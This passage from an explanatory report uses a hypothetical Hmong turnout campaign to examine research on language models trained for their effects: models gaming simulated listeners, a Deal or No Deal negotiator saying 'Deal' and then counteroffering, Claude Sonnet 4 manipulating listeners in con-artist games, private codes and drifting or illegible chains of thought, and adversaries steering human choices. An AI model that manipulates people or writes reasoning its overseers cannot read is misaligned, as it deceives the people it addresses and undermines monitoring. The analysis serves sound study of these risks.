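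Most of the other changes OpenAI announced depend on people who can read the output. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when trials with users look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. The campaign could copy that last idea at a modest cost, since a translator would need to read only a few dozen complaints instead of 50,000 messages.

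### Practicing on a simulated listener

A simulated listener's reactions take the place of a reward model's predictions, and a speaker can learn to exploit that listener's quirks.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, training the speaker, a small Llama model, on one simulated listener also made it more persuasive to two others, but unevenly. The speaker argued for claims taken mostly from online debates, and each listener rated its support for the claim on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far the speaker moved that support over three rounds of conversation.

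| Simulated listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The improvement with Qwen was small and may be noise. The choice of listener mattered much more than the training. Before any training, the same speaker moved Mistral about six times as far as it moved Llama. A score from one simulated listener is therefore a poor guide to how far a real person would move.

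The three listeners are also more alike than three people would be. All are language models with the same instructions, which told them to update their beliefs rationally and assured them that the speaker used information objectively. Anything that exploits a weakness they share would work on all three. In a sample conversation with a stronger speaker, the listener asked for specific data and moved closer to agreeing after it received a string of precise statistics, which a person could have looked up.

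The researchers had 45 people judge conversations between models, but nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves. They thought the simulated listener had changed its opinion in a reasonable direction in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. This suggests that the listener's reactions look plausible, which is a much lower standard than predicting what people would do. El and Zou's study is better evidence on that question, because real people compared the sales pitches and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's a little more than half the time.

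Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make simulated listeners more like people by giving them equations for how to change their minds. One of these, Grether's α-β model, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule. For a juror who hears a piece of evidence *s*, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid s)}{P(\text{innocent}\mid s)}=\left(\frac{P(s\mid\text{guilty})}{P(s\mid\text{innocent})}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

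When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror starts 20% sure of guilt and hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. By Bayes' rule she should end at 50%. If she overreacts to the evidence, with β at 2, she ends at 80%, and if she underreacts, with β at 0.5, she ends at 33%. A smaller α would mean she gave less weight to her starting belief.

To find realistic values, the researchers used 56,623 Old Bailey cases to estimate α, β and the level of belief needed to convict for each of 446 sessions. They had models play the judge in ten of the sessions and compared the models' decisions with the recorded verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the verdict in 80.2% of cases when its prompt contained the equation and in 71.1% when the prompt only described the judge's habits in words. Four other models also did better with the equation, while two Llama models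 did slightly worse.

These figures don't establish that the simulated judges would react to a speaker as people would. The researchers appear to have estimated the values from the same sessions they tested on, which makes a good match easier. A simulated judge who always convicted would also match every conviction, which might be a large share of the trials. Most importantly, a verdict records one decision about the case the court heard. Training a persuasive speaker requires knowing how that decision would have changed if somebody had argued the case differently.

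Cheng and colleagues also used the equations to train speakers, who acted as prosecutors, and the results give more reason to worry about quirks. They trained some prosecutors only against listeners told to follow Bayes' rule, and others against a mix of listeners who reasoned in different ways. GPT-5-mini played all of these listeners. They then tested the prosecutors on listeners with the values estimated from the Old Bailey sessions. Belief in guilt started at 50%, so it could rise by at most 50 percentage points.

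| Speaker | Trained on Bayesian listeners only | Trained on mixed listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7 points | 44.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.4 points | 34.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 41.9 points | 39.0 points |

The Llama speaker trained only on Bayesian listeners could move listeners of that kind by 45.4 points, but it lost over 40% of that effect when the listeners reasoned differently. The Qwen speaker lost more than half. The pattern did not hold for Mistral, which did slightly better without a mixture of listeners in training.

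The two studies' results on how well persuasion transfers seem to conflict because the studies changed different things. In the earlier study, the speaker addressed new models that had the same instructions to be rational. In the later study, it addressed the same model with instructions to weigh evidence differently, and that change mattered more for two of the three speakers. Real voters differ in how they weigh evidence, so a speaker trained only on rational listeners may persuade them less well than the campaign expects.

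The choice of simulated listener also affects safety tests. Cheng and colleagues had models play two manipulation games, including one where the speaker is a con artist trying to get money. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to Bayesian listeners but often manipulated others, especially those based on Grether's model. A company that tested it only on Bayesian listeners would have underestimated the danger.

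The Hmong campaign can check a simulated voter against real turnout without reading its replies. It could send each of several messages to a randomly chosen group of voters and see whether the messages that worked best on the simulated voter also brought out the most people. To detect an effect as small as the civic-duty letter's, it would need about 10,000 voters per message. It would also have to repeat the check after training, because a simulation that ranks the old messages correctly may still be wrong about the new ones.

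## How messages lose their ordinary meaning

In the cases so far, a translator could have found the lies, threats or flattery by reading the speaker's messages. Training on effects can also change what the words mean, so a translator may read every message fluently and still report the wrong content. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of models that learn a task together, where the listener can learn whatever new usage the speaker develops. Hmong voters, however, already have a language and won't learn a new one from a text message.

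### Codes invented from nothing

Researchers who study *emergent communication* give models with no training in language a task they can solve only by signaling to each other. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a guessing game with cartoon scenes. The speaker gets two pictures and is told which one is the target. It sends a message of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100, and the listener picks a picture. The speaker's reward is 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 otherwise. The listener is trained at the same time, on the correct answers.

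On pairs of similar pictures, the listener eventually chose correctly 98% of the time. People who got the same messages were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

This should be expected, because the reward does not depend on what each symbol stands for. Suppose the models use symbol 17 for a tent and symbol 42 for a bear. If both models swapped the two symbols, they would win exactly as often. There are 100!, or about 10<sup>158</sup>, ways to reassign the symbols, and they all earn the same reward. A person who sees only the messages cannot tell which assignment the models reached.

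Such codes can also lack the regularities that might help someone decipher them. Lazaridou and colleagues cite earlier findings that common meanings don't have shorter signals in invented codes, as they tend to in human languages, and that the meaning of a phrase isn't built from the meanings of its parts.

No campaign would start from random symbols, because its first messages would bring nobody to the polls. But many principals start with a model that already writes well and then reward it for results, and that model is still free to reassign meanings in the same way.

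### Negotiators that started from English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a model to imitate them. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which it bargained against another copy of itself and was rewarded with the points it earned.

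When both copies of the model learned from the reward, their messages moved away from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this in one sentence but don't measure it. In response, they kept the partner fixed and made one update on the human negotiations after every four updates on the reward.

The model then stayed fairly close to English. Its perplexity on human messages, which measures how poorly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model was about as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely ones. The researchers point out that the rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

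Still, the strongest version of the model, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each reply, sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" but then made a counteroffer instead of accepting. In the human negotiations, messages that began this way usually came near the end, and the other person rarely kept bargaining afterwards. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had learned this pattern and used the words to get its offers accepted.

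The phrase probably worked better on the fixed partner than on people, who found it frustrating. Against the imitation model, the strongest version averaged 8.3 points to its partner's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 to their 4.2, and only 57% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the imitation model. Much of this difference arose because it kept repeating the same demand, and some people preferred to walk away with nothing.

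### Two elephants and a lion

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game that let them measure language drift directly. The speaker translates a French picture caption into English, and the listener translates that English into German. The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the correct German caption. Both models could translate before the game began and keep learning during it, but nothing in the reward depends on whether the speaker's message is still English.

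The researchers describe what could happen to a message that means "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint on the speaker, it might become "floopy globber". If the speaker must write fluent English, it might become "democracy is a political system". Either would work if the listener had learned to translate it as two elephants and a lion. These examples are invented, but the second shows a serious problem with checking messages by whether they read well, because a fluent sentence can carry a meaning unrelated to its words.

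To measure how far the messages drifted from their ordinary meaning, Lee and colleagues compared the English messages and the German translations with human-written captions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference. They also tested two additional rewards as constraints on the messages. The reward for fluency was based on how probable the message was under a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The reward for meaning was based on how well a second model could match the message to the original picture.

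| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the listener learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, picture reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both learn, fluency reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, fluency and picture rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

A principal who looked only at the German would have seen the unconstrained pair improve by eight points, with no sign that the English had lost more than half its score. One caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The unconstrained speaker left out the word "man" and ended its message by repeating "table" over and over, but the German sentence still described an older man looking at a table.

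Word meanings changed too. One unconstrained speaker used "punk" for a child. In 35 test captions where the human English version contained "child", it wrote "punk" 15 times, and the listener could still produce the German word for child. The training data contained no example linking the two words, so this use must have developed during the game. A translator checking that speaker's messages would have taken "punk" in its ordinary sense and misreported what they described.

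Fluency was a poor guide to meaning in the real messages as well. The speaker with only the fluency reward wrote messages that were slightly more probable under the language model than those of the speaker with both rewards, but further from the human captions. BLEU probably also overstates how much meaning the fluency reward restored, because it depends heavily on wording and ordinary phrases can raise the score.

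Both constraints raised the German score as well as the English one. Keeping the speaker's messages close to English seems to have helped it find a good code, because a speaker free to use any string of words has to search through an enormous number of bad ones.

The Hmong campaign could apply these constraints without reading Hmong. It would need a language model that knows Hmong well and a collection of pictures with Hmong captions, both of which are much scarcer than in English. Many messages also have nothing to do with a picture. A photograph can help confirm that a caption is about a child, but not that the registration deadline is October 7.

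### True captions with a private meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues later trained speakers that already knew English. They distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down, as in one speaker's "mike is jenny on the the tent". In semantic drift, the sentence is grammatical but the words no longer fit the picture. One speaker wrote that "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground, apparently using "tree" for "ground". In pragmatic drift, a listener interprets a message differently than a person would.

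Pragmatic drift can occur even when every sentence is fluent and true. Researchers tested this by letting the speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture. In one game it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess which picture was meant, but the machine listener picked the right one. The two models had come to share some extra meaning, such as that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker.

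A speaker and listener can develop private conventions even when the speaker can only choose among a few fixed sentences. Picking one of five captions can convey up to log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits, and identifying one of two pictures takes only one bit. The more the pair learned from the reward, the more they relied on such conventions. When the game trained only the part of the speaker that chose captions, the machine listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When it also trained the parts of both models that process the pictures, the machine listener improved to 96% and people fell to 88%.

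One of the safer options for the campaign is to let the speaker choose only among 20 reminders that a translator has approved. The protection is limited, because a machine listener that learns alongside the speaker could come to treat reminder 7 as an instruction, even though the translator approved every word.

For speakers that wrote their own sentences, a high score with the machine listener was also a poor predictor of success with people. One speaker learned captioning and the game at the same time, with little weight on captioning. Its own listener was right 94% of the time, but people were right only 71% of the time. People were right 78% of the time with a model that had only learned to caption pictures, so training on the game had made the first speaker worse at communicating with people.

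The best speakers left the captioning model unchanged and learned only to choose among 20 of its captions. People given captions from one of these speakers were right 86% of the time, slightly more often than the machine listener. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study, choosing among drafts doesn't change the model that writes them, so the wording can drift less.

### How severe the drift is

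In *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (2022), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues repeated the translation game and concluded that earlier work had exaggerated the problem. Their unconstrained speaker's English score fell by 2.6 BLEU points, while the German score rose by 12.3. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the English score fell by 14.8. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the two groups calculated BLEU differently and the later models were better translators to begin with, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

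Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the main reason is when training stopped. In the earlier experiments, the English kept getting worse after the German score leveled off, so the extra training added drift with almost no benefit. They adjusted their own training so that each method would reach its best combined English and German score at about the same point.

They could stop at the best combined score because they had English captions to compare with. The Hmong campaign has no such reference, so it can't do the same. It can still stop training when turnout levels off, and their account of the earlier experiments suggests that this would avoid much of the damage. But turnout is noisy, and a campaign hoping for one more point may keep training.

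A KL penalty removed the remaining drift. The researchers measured it against a running average of the speaker's own recent weights rather than a frozen reference model. The English score stayed at 32.6 and the German score reached 29.8, just below the unconstrained pair's 30.3. They also tried another remedy, seeded iterated learning, but couldn't reproduce its published results.

They also found that the listener could still understand ordinary English. A company that trains a booking assistant with a simulated customer may therefore get an assistant that understands real customers, even if the simulated customer has started to write strangely. The campaign, however, wants to use the speaker, which is the model that may write strangely.

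The 2022 results suggest that severe drift can be avoided in this game, at least by researchers who can measure it. They are consistent with the finding that rewarding only the German leaves the English free to change.

### A definition and three theorems

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) try to establish when drift can occur in today's reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

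Sullivan and Koller treat human language as a fixed probability distribution, *P*<sub>HL</sub>, over what people would write in response to a prompt. Nobody knows this distribution, but their proofs only require that it exists. They define the drift of a model π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is a prompt and each output includes both the reasoning and the answer. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this measure averages over what people write, so it gets large when the model becomes very unlikely to produce something that people do produce.

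They prove three results:

1. Training on the correctness of final answers sets no upper limit on drift.
2. Supervised fine-tuning does set a finite limit.
3. For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward.

The proof that RLVR sets no limit on drift uses a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer, but only after the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. Mixing this model into the original one in increasing proportions never lowers the reward, but makes the drift grow without bound. This formalizes the point that a reward for effects doesn't settle what the speaker says. It doesn't mean that real training would follow this path, because the proof counts any sequence of models as a training run if the reward never goes down.

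Supervised fine-tuning is different because the examples come from a fixed source. A model that fits the source at least as well as it did at the start can't make the source's text arbitrarily unlikely, which limits how far the model can move from human language. The limit may be very high, though. The theorem holds even when a developer fine-tunes a model on gibberish and the model learns to produce it.

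The third result is the most alarming, but its proof does not support Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that more capable models will be harder to read. They also conclude from the result that developers can't restrain drift without giving up some reward, and they infer the loss of readability from this.

### Clear answers with unlimited drift

The proof of the third result depends on the wrong answers that people sometimes give. A model that always gives the best answer earns the highest possible reward, but it has infinite drift by this definition because it never gives those wrong answers.

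Suppose that when asked for 7 + 5, people write "12" 99% of the time and "13" 1% of the time. A model that writes "13" with probability *p* has a drift of

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{1-p}+0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{p}$$

| Probability of writing "13" | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.08 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 |
| Never | Infinite |

The model that always writes "12" is legible and has infinite drift. So would a model that always explained its answer in the same clear English paragraph, because people would sometimes phrase the explanation differently. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model has to become illegible to earn the highest reward.

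The size of the drift is more informative than whether it is unlimited. A model that writes gibberish, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving any answer a person would write, has a drift of about 27.6 nats. The model that writes "13" once in a trillion answers has a drift of 0.22 nats. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't establish how quickly drift has to rise with reward. On a task like this one, a model could get very close to the maximum reward with almost no drift.

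They also acknowledge that the drift in their third theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote the usual mistaken human reasoning for a problem most people get wrong, and then gave the right answer, the reasoning would no longer mean what it appears to mean. This is a fair point, but the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, as a few people would. Similarly, an exam paper with clear work and every answer right is very different from the typical paper but no harder to read.

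The evidence is mixed on whether keeping messages legible reduces performance. In the translation game, keeping the speaker close to English improved the German translations. For reasoning models, there is some evidence that legibility reduces performance slightly.

### Tests on three small models

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on grade-school math problems: Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters each and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They trained each model by RLVR and separately by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each method, for 30 runs in total.

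Since nobody can calculate drift as they define it, they measured legibility instead. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then read the part before the cut, without the original problem, and tried to guess the first model's answer. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong.

Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning. The overall difference in legibility across all the cuts was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, where a negative number means the reasoning was less legible after RLVR. For Qwen the difference was 0.02, so its reasoning was about equally legible after either method. The results were similar when the researchers compared versions with nearly the same accuracy.

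Sullivan and Koller had predicted this from what each model could do beforehand. The original Qwen model often solved the problem and then kept going by inventing more. Its accuracy rose to 79% with RLVR, but about two-thirds of the improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma could solve very few of the problems at first and had to learn new behavior, reaching 23% and 12%. Sullivan and Koller argue that new ways of writing develop as a side effect when a model has to find new ways of solving problems.

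Three models are too few to establish this. Llama and Gemma differ from Qwen in many other ways, and all the tests used one set of problems. The comparison also favors supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to copy clear worked solutions. A reader may also fail to guess an answer because the reasoning is muddled or wrong, even if its words have their ordinary meanings.

The drift was also mild, and a person can still follow the odd wording. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to wash a dog. A Llama model trained by RLVR wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", but it applied the problem's discount correctly and got the right price. In another problem, it wrote 2 − 25 = 23 where it needed 25 − 2.

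In a further test, the readers were other runs of the same model, trained the same way with a different seed. For Llama and Gemma, these readers also followed RLVR reasoning less well than reasoning from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers take this to mean that each run developed its own habits. If so, the campaign couldn't rely on a second copy of its speaker, trained on the same elections, to explain the first one's messages.

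The method comes partly from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which studied 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 larger models. The researchers gave weaker models the beginning of each piece and measured how often they reached the correct answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and near the top for accuracy.

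Reasoning that skips steps, as an expert's notes do, can be hard for a weaker reader to follow even when every word keeps its usual meaning. This is a different problem from a word changing its meaning, as when "punk" means "child". A test of whether readers reach the answer can't distinguish skipped steps from changed meanings, so it gives only indirect evidence of drift in meaning.

### Reasoning written for the model itself

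A reasoning model's chain of thought can be seen as a message in which the model is both speaker and listener, since it writes the text and then uses it to produce the answer. Under RLVR, the reward depends on how this text affects the model's later output. The speaker and listener share all their weights, so they can easily change together, like the pairs that learned the guessing game.

To test whether their small models used the text of their reasoning, Sullivan and Koller replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length that the same model had written for another problem. In the models trained by RLVR, the average probability of the original answer fell by 0.34 to 0.92, depending on the model and the run. These models' answers therefore depended on the reasoning text, even when a reader found it hard to follow.

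DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-documented example of unconstrained training at large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes rewarding this model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek used a KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001, and every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. A penalty like this slows the model's drift but doesn't keep it close to the original model, because the reference keeps changing.

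For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company started with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The added reward made the reasoning more readable and slightly reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller cite this as support for their third theorem. But they point out that bilingual people mix languages all the time, so it isn't clear that the model's original mixing of languages was drift. Performance may have dropped because the reward kept the model from using whichever language suited the problem.

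The Hmong campaign could calculate the same reward with a word list. The list would detect a speaker that switched to English, but a Hmong sentence about democracy would still earn the full reward when the message was supposed to be about elephants.

OpenAI's o3 learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", according to a commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*. The commenter thinks the writing changed because no reward kept it close to human writing, and doubts that it is an efficient private code, since such a code would be unlikely to repeat a word. Training could cause this change by accident, because rewarding an output that ends with the right answer makes its meaningless words more likely along with the useful ones.

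The evidence from open models that reasoning becomes illegible is weaker than researchers once thought. Jose (2025) reported illegible reasoning in several models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that removing the illegible parts made the answers worse. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with the same code and questions but a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28. No response scored above 5, whereas 20.3% had scored 7 or higher in the original test.

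The model also did better when its reasoning was legible. It got 40.5% of the answers right, compared with 36.6% in the original test, where 42 of the 60 most illegible responses led to wrong answers. The most likely explanation is that the first company had set up the model badly, which damaged both its writing and its answers.

Jose accepted that the setup had contaminated the results, and regretted making such strong claims. Jose still sees some value in the evidence that models can use illegible text, and notes that such text might help a model, though less than clear reasoning would have. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing the behavior in open models, and warns about relying on another model to judge what is illegible. So DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's models remain reasonable examples of models whose reasoning became harder to read, but R1 is a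 poor example of a model that needs gibberish to think.

### Human and machine listeners

The listener largely determines how far a speaker can drift from ordinary meaning. Suppose training shifted the campaign's speaker toward using the Hmong word for "Tuesday" to mean "Wednesday". Voters would come on the wrong day, turnout would fall, and training would reverse the change. Human listeners keep the speaker using language as they understand it, at least when the effect depends on their understanding. Some text may influence listeners without being understood, and they would not prevent drift in that text.

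The reward preserves meaning only in the parts of a message that affect the result. For example, if voters turn out whether or not they can follow a message's sentence about school funding, the reward won't keep that sentence meaningful.

A machine listener that learns with the speaker does not keep words to their ordinary meanings, because it can learn that "Tuesday" means "Wednesday". A fixed listener does better, but it only teaches the speaker to be understood by that listener, which may not understand words as people do. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained some of their speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. The share of the time that people understood the speaker rose from 69% to 75% for one speaker and from 81% to 86% for another. For a third, it fell from 71% to 68%, even though the fixed listener understood that speaker 80% of the time.

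A campaign that trains only on simulated voters should therefore keep them fixed unless it can retrain them on real people's responses to the speaker's latest messages. If it retrains them without real responses, they may learn to respond to language that no Hmong speaker would recognize.

People can also adapt, although much more slowly. Friends and colleagues develop private uses for words, which psychologists call conceptual pacts. If a campaign texts the same voters for years, a harmless-sounding phrase might come to remind them of an earlier threat, and a newly hired translator would miss the reference.

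## Influence that does not travel through meaning

Suppose the Hmong campaign hires a translator who never makes a mistake. She reads a text message and reports that it means "Your vote matters, so come on Tuesday," but doesn't mention that the original rhymes. If voters responded to the rhyme, her report would be accurate but leave out why the message worked.

An effect is *non-semantic* if a faithful paraphrase of the message would not reproduce it. A translator who knows what every word means can still miss such an effect. This makes it a different problem from language drift, where a translator could in principle learn the new meanings.

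### The paraphrase test

The definition suggests an experiment. Someone rewrites the message several times in other words, and the campaign sends the original and the paraphrases to randomly chosen groups. If *E*(*m*) is the effect of the original and *E*(*m*<sub>1</sub>), …, *E*(*m*<sub>k</sub>) are the effects of *k* paraphrases, the estimate of the non-semantic part is

$$N(m)=E(m)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}E(m_i)$$

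If the original raises turnout by 6 points and the paraphrases raise it by 4 on average, the other 2 points came from something the paraphrases lost, which could still be part of the meaning. To some refugees, "Public records show who voted" is a threat, and a paraphrase such as "Voting is a matter of record" might lose the threat. A faithful paraphrase has to keep what the message implies as well as what it states.

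Rhyme is a fairly clear case. In *The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999), 60 students rated the accuracy of unfamiliar sayings such as "Woes unite foes", or versions with a synonym that broke the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". On a nine-point scale, they rated the rhyming sayings 6.38 and the two kinds of altered version 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all three about equally easy to understand. All 60 said they did not believe that rhyming sayings were more accurate, so asking voters why a message convinced them might not reveal the effect.

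Some of the paraphrases were clumsy, though, such as "Little chops will tumble great oaks" for "Little strokes will tumble great oaks". Twenty people in a pilot study saw no difference in meaning between the versions, but awkward wording rather than the lost rhyme could explain part of the gap. In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), rhyme's advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content.

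The follow-up suggests that people mistake ease of reading for truth. *Rhyme as reason*, a later eye-tracking study, also found that rhyming couplets seemed more meaningful, but it did not find that rhyme made them easier to read in general. The effect of rhyme is therefore better established than its cause.

Repetition is harder to classify. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cite a 1977 experiment in which repeating unsupported trivia statements made people more likely to rate them as true. If the campaign sends ten reminders, paraphrasing each one does not remove the repetition. To test whether repetition has an effect, the campaign would have to compare the ten reminders with a single message that says everything they said. Even then, a voter may take ten texts in a day to mean that the matter is urgent, so some of the effect could still come from meaning.

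The basic test cannot detect the effect of timing. A reminder sent two hours before the polls close may work better than the same words sent a week earlier, but a paraphrase sent at that hour would have the same advantage. To measure the effect of timing, the campaign would have to keep the words the same and vary when it sends them.

Changing the word order often changes the meaning, as in "the mayor sued the clinic" and "the clinic sued the mayor". It can also change only the pattern. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, people judge sayings like "All for one, one for all" to be more accurate than paraphrases that break the mirrored order. An intermediate case is a text that mentions a fine before the polling hours, where reversing the two keeps the facts but changes the emphasis. The tester has to decide in advance whether a faithful paraphrase must preserve emphasis.

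### Steering people without words

The speaker in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) was a program that used no language. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, using data from 484 players. They then trained a second model, the adversary, to steer the choices predicted by this network, which was in effect a simulated listener. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people.

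Players chose between a left and a right square 100 times and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, whenever they won. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, and its own reward depended on how often the player chose a target side. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

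The adversary usually began by rewarding the target side. Once a player had settled on that side, the adversary put rewards on the other side, where the player was unlikely to find them. If a player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target side more often. Some players tended to try the other side once and then return, so the adversary put rewards there just after they had left.

Each smiley face truthfully reported a reward, and replacing it with the words "You won a cent" would probably have changed little, so this is not strictly a case of influence without meaning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a player found 22 rewards in 70 tries of the target and 5 in 30 tries of the other side. With success rates of 31% and 17%, the player would sensibly prefer the target, though the sample was misleading. A translator who labeled every piece of feedback correctly would find only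 true statements, so she would also need the rewards that the player never saw to detect the manipulation.

A second game came closer to isolating the effect of order. Players pressed the space bar when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual player. It put more of the rare symbols toward the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Each symbol meant the same thing in either order, but the effect was small, at about two extra errors in 350 trials.

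In the third game, people decided how much of 20 units to entrust to the adversary in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. When rewarded for its own earnings, it repaid generously at first and much less later, and it earned more than a partner that repaid at random. When rewarded for equal earnings, it narrowed the gap between the players' earnings. Early generosity is a meaningful signal, so a reader who saw all the rounds together could have understood the first strategy.

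The adversary did somewhat better against the simulated player in the first game, steering 76.4% of its choices. Its success also depended on training against an accurate model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered only 58.1% of choices when the researchers tested it on the network that imitated people.

Later work extended the first game to more people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which each of 3,521 participants played against one of several algorithms, again with 25 rewards on each side. One algorithm rewarded the target side in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern when a participant chose the other side. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) found that quantitative models of human choice steered people most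 successfully in this kind of task. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to detect such reward schedules.

All of these studies used artificial games in which the adversary controlled small payments. The Hmong campaign doesn't pay its voters. Its speaker could still learn to praise some replies and stay silent after others, but the games don't show how much that would influence anyone's vote.

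### Gibberish that works on models

A machine listener can respond to text that has no clear meaning for a person. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for other language models. The network was rewarded for how well the other model then did a task, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. The listener's weights stayed fixed, so it couldn't learn a private code along with the network.

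The best prompts were often gibberish. One task was to rewrite Yelp reviews to make negative ones positive or positive ones negative. A prompt that worked well was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The main score was the product of ratings for keeping the content, achieving the new tone and writing grammatically.

| Prompt for the largest GPT-2 model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.6 |
| Five random tokens | 34.7 |
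| Written by people | 53.4 |
| Trained for reward | 61.4 |

Random gibberish hardly helped, so the effect depended on the particular strings that training had found. When Deng and colleagues restricted the network to fluent prompts, it produced phrases such as "I love my life (", and scores fell sharply, including the rating for keeping the content, which dropped from 72.1 to 52.4.

However, the fluent prompts were not paraphrases of the gibberish, and the restriction also gave the network fewer strings to choose from. "Compare" and "either" may also have had useful associations for the model. The experiment shows that the best prompts didn't need to make sense to people, but it doesn't show how much of their effect a faithful paraphrase would lose, or whether such a paraphrase is possible.

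The strings also worked on models that were not used to train them. Two-token prompts learned on a medium-sized GPT-2 model let RoBERTa-large, a different kind of model, classify 90.5% of film reviews correctly. Prompts learned on RoBERTa-large itself reached 90.7%, and a handwritten prompt reached 82.8%. Prompts often transferred less well from larger models to smaller ones.

These models are old and small by current standards, so the numbers are a poor guide to how newer models would respond. Still, the results show that a speaker trained against simulated voters might find a string that makes several of them promise to vote, even though it means nothing to a real voter.

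### Traits passed through unrelated data

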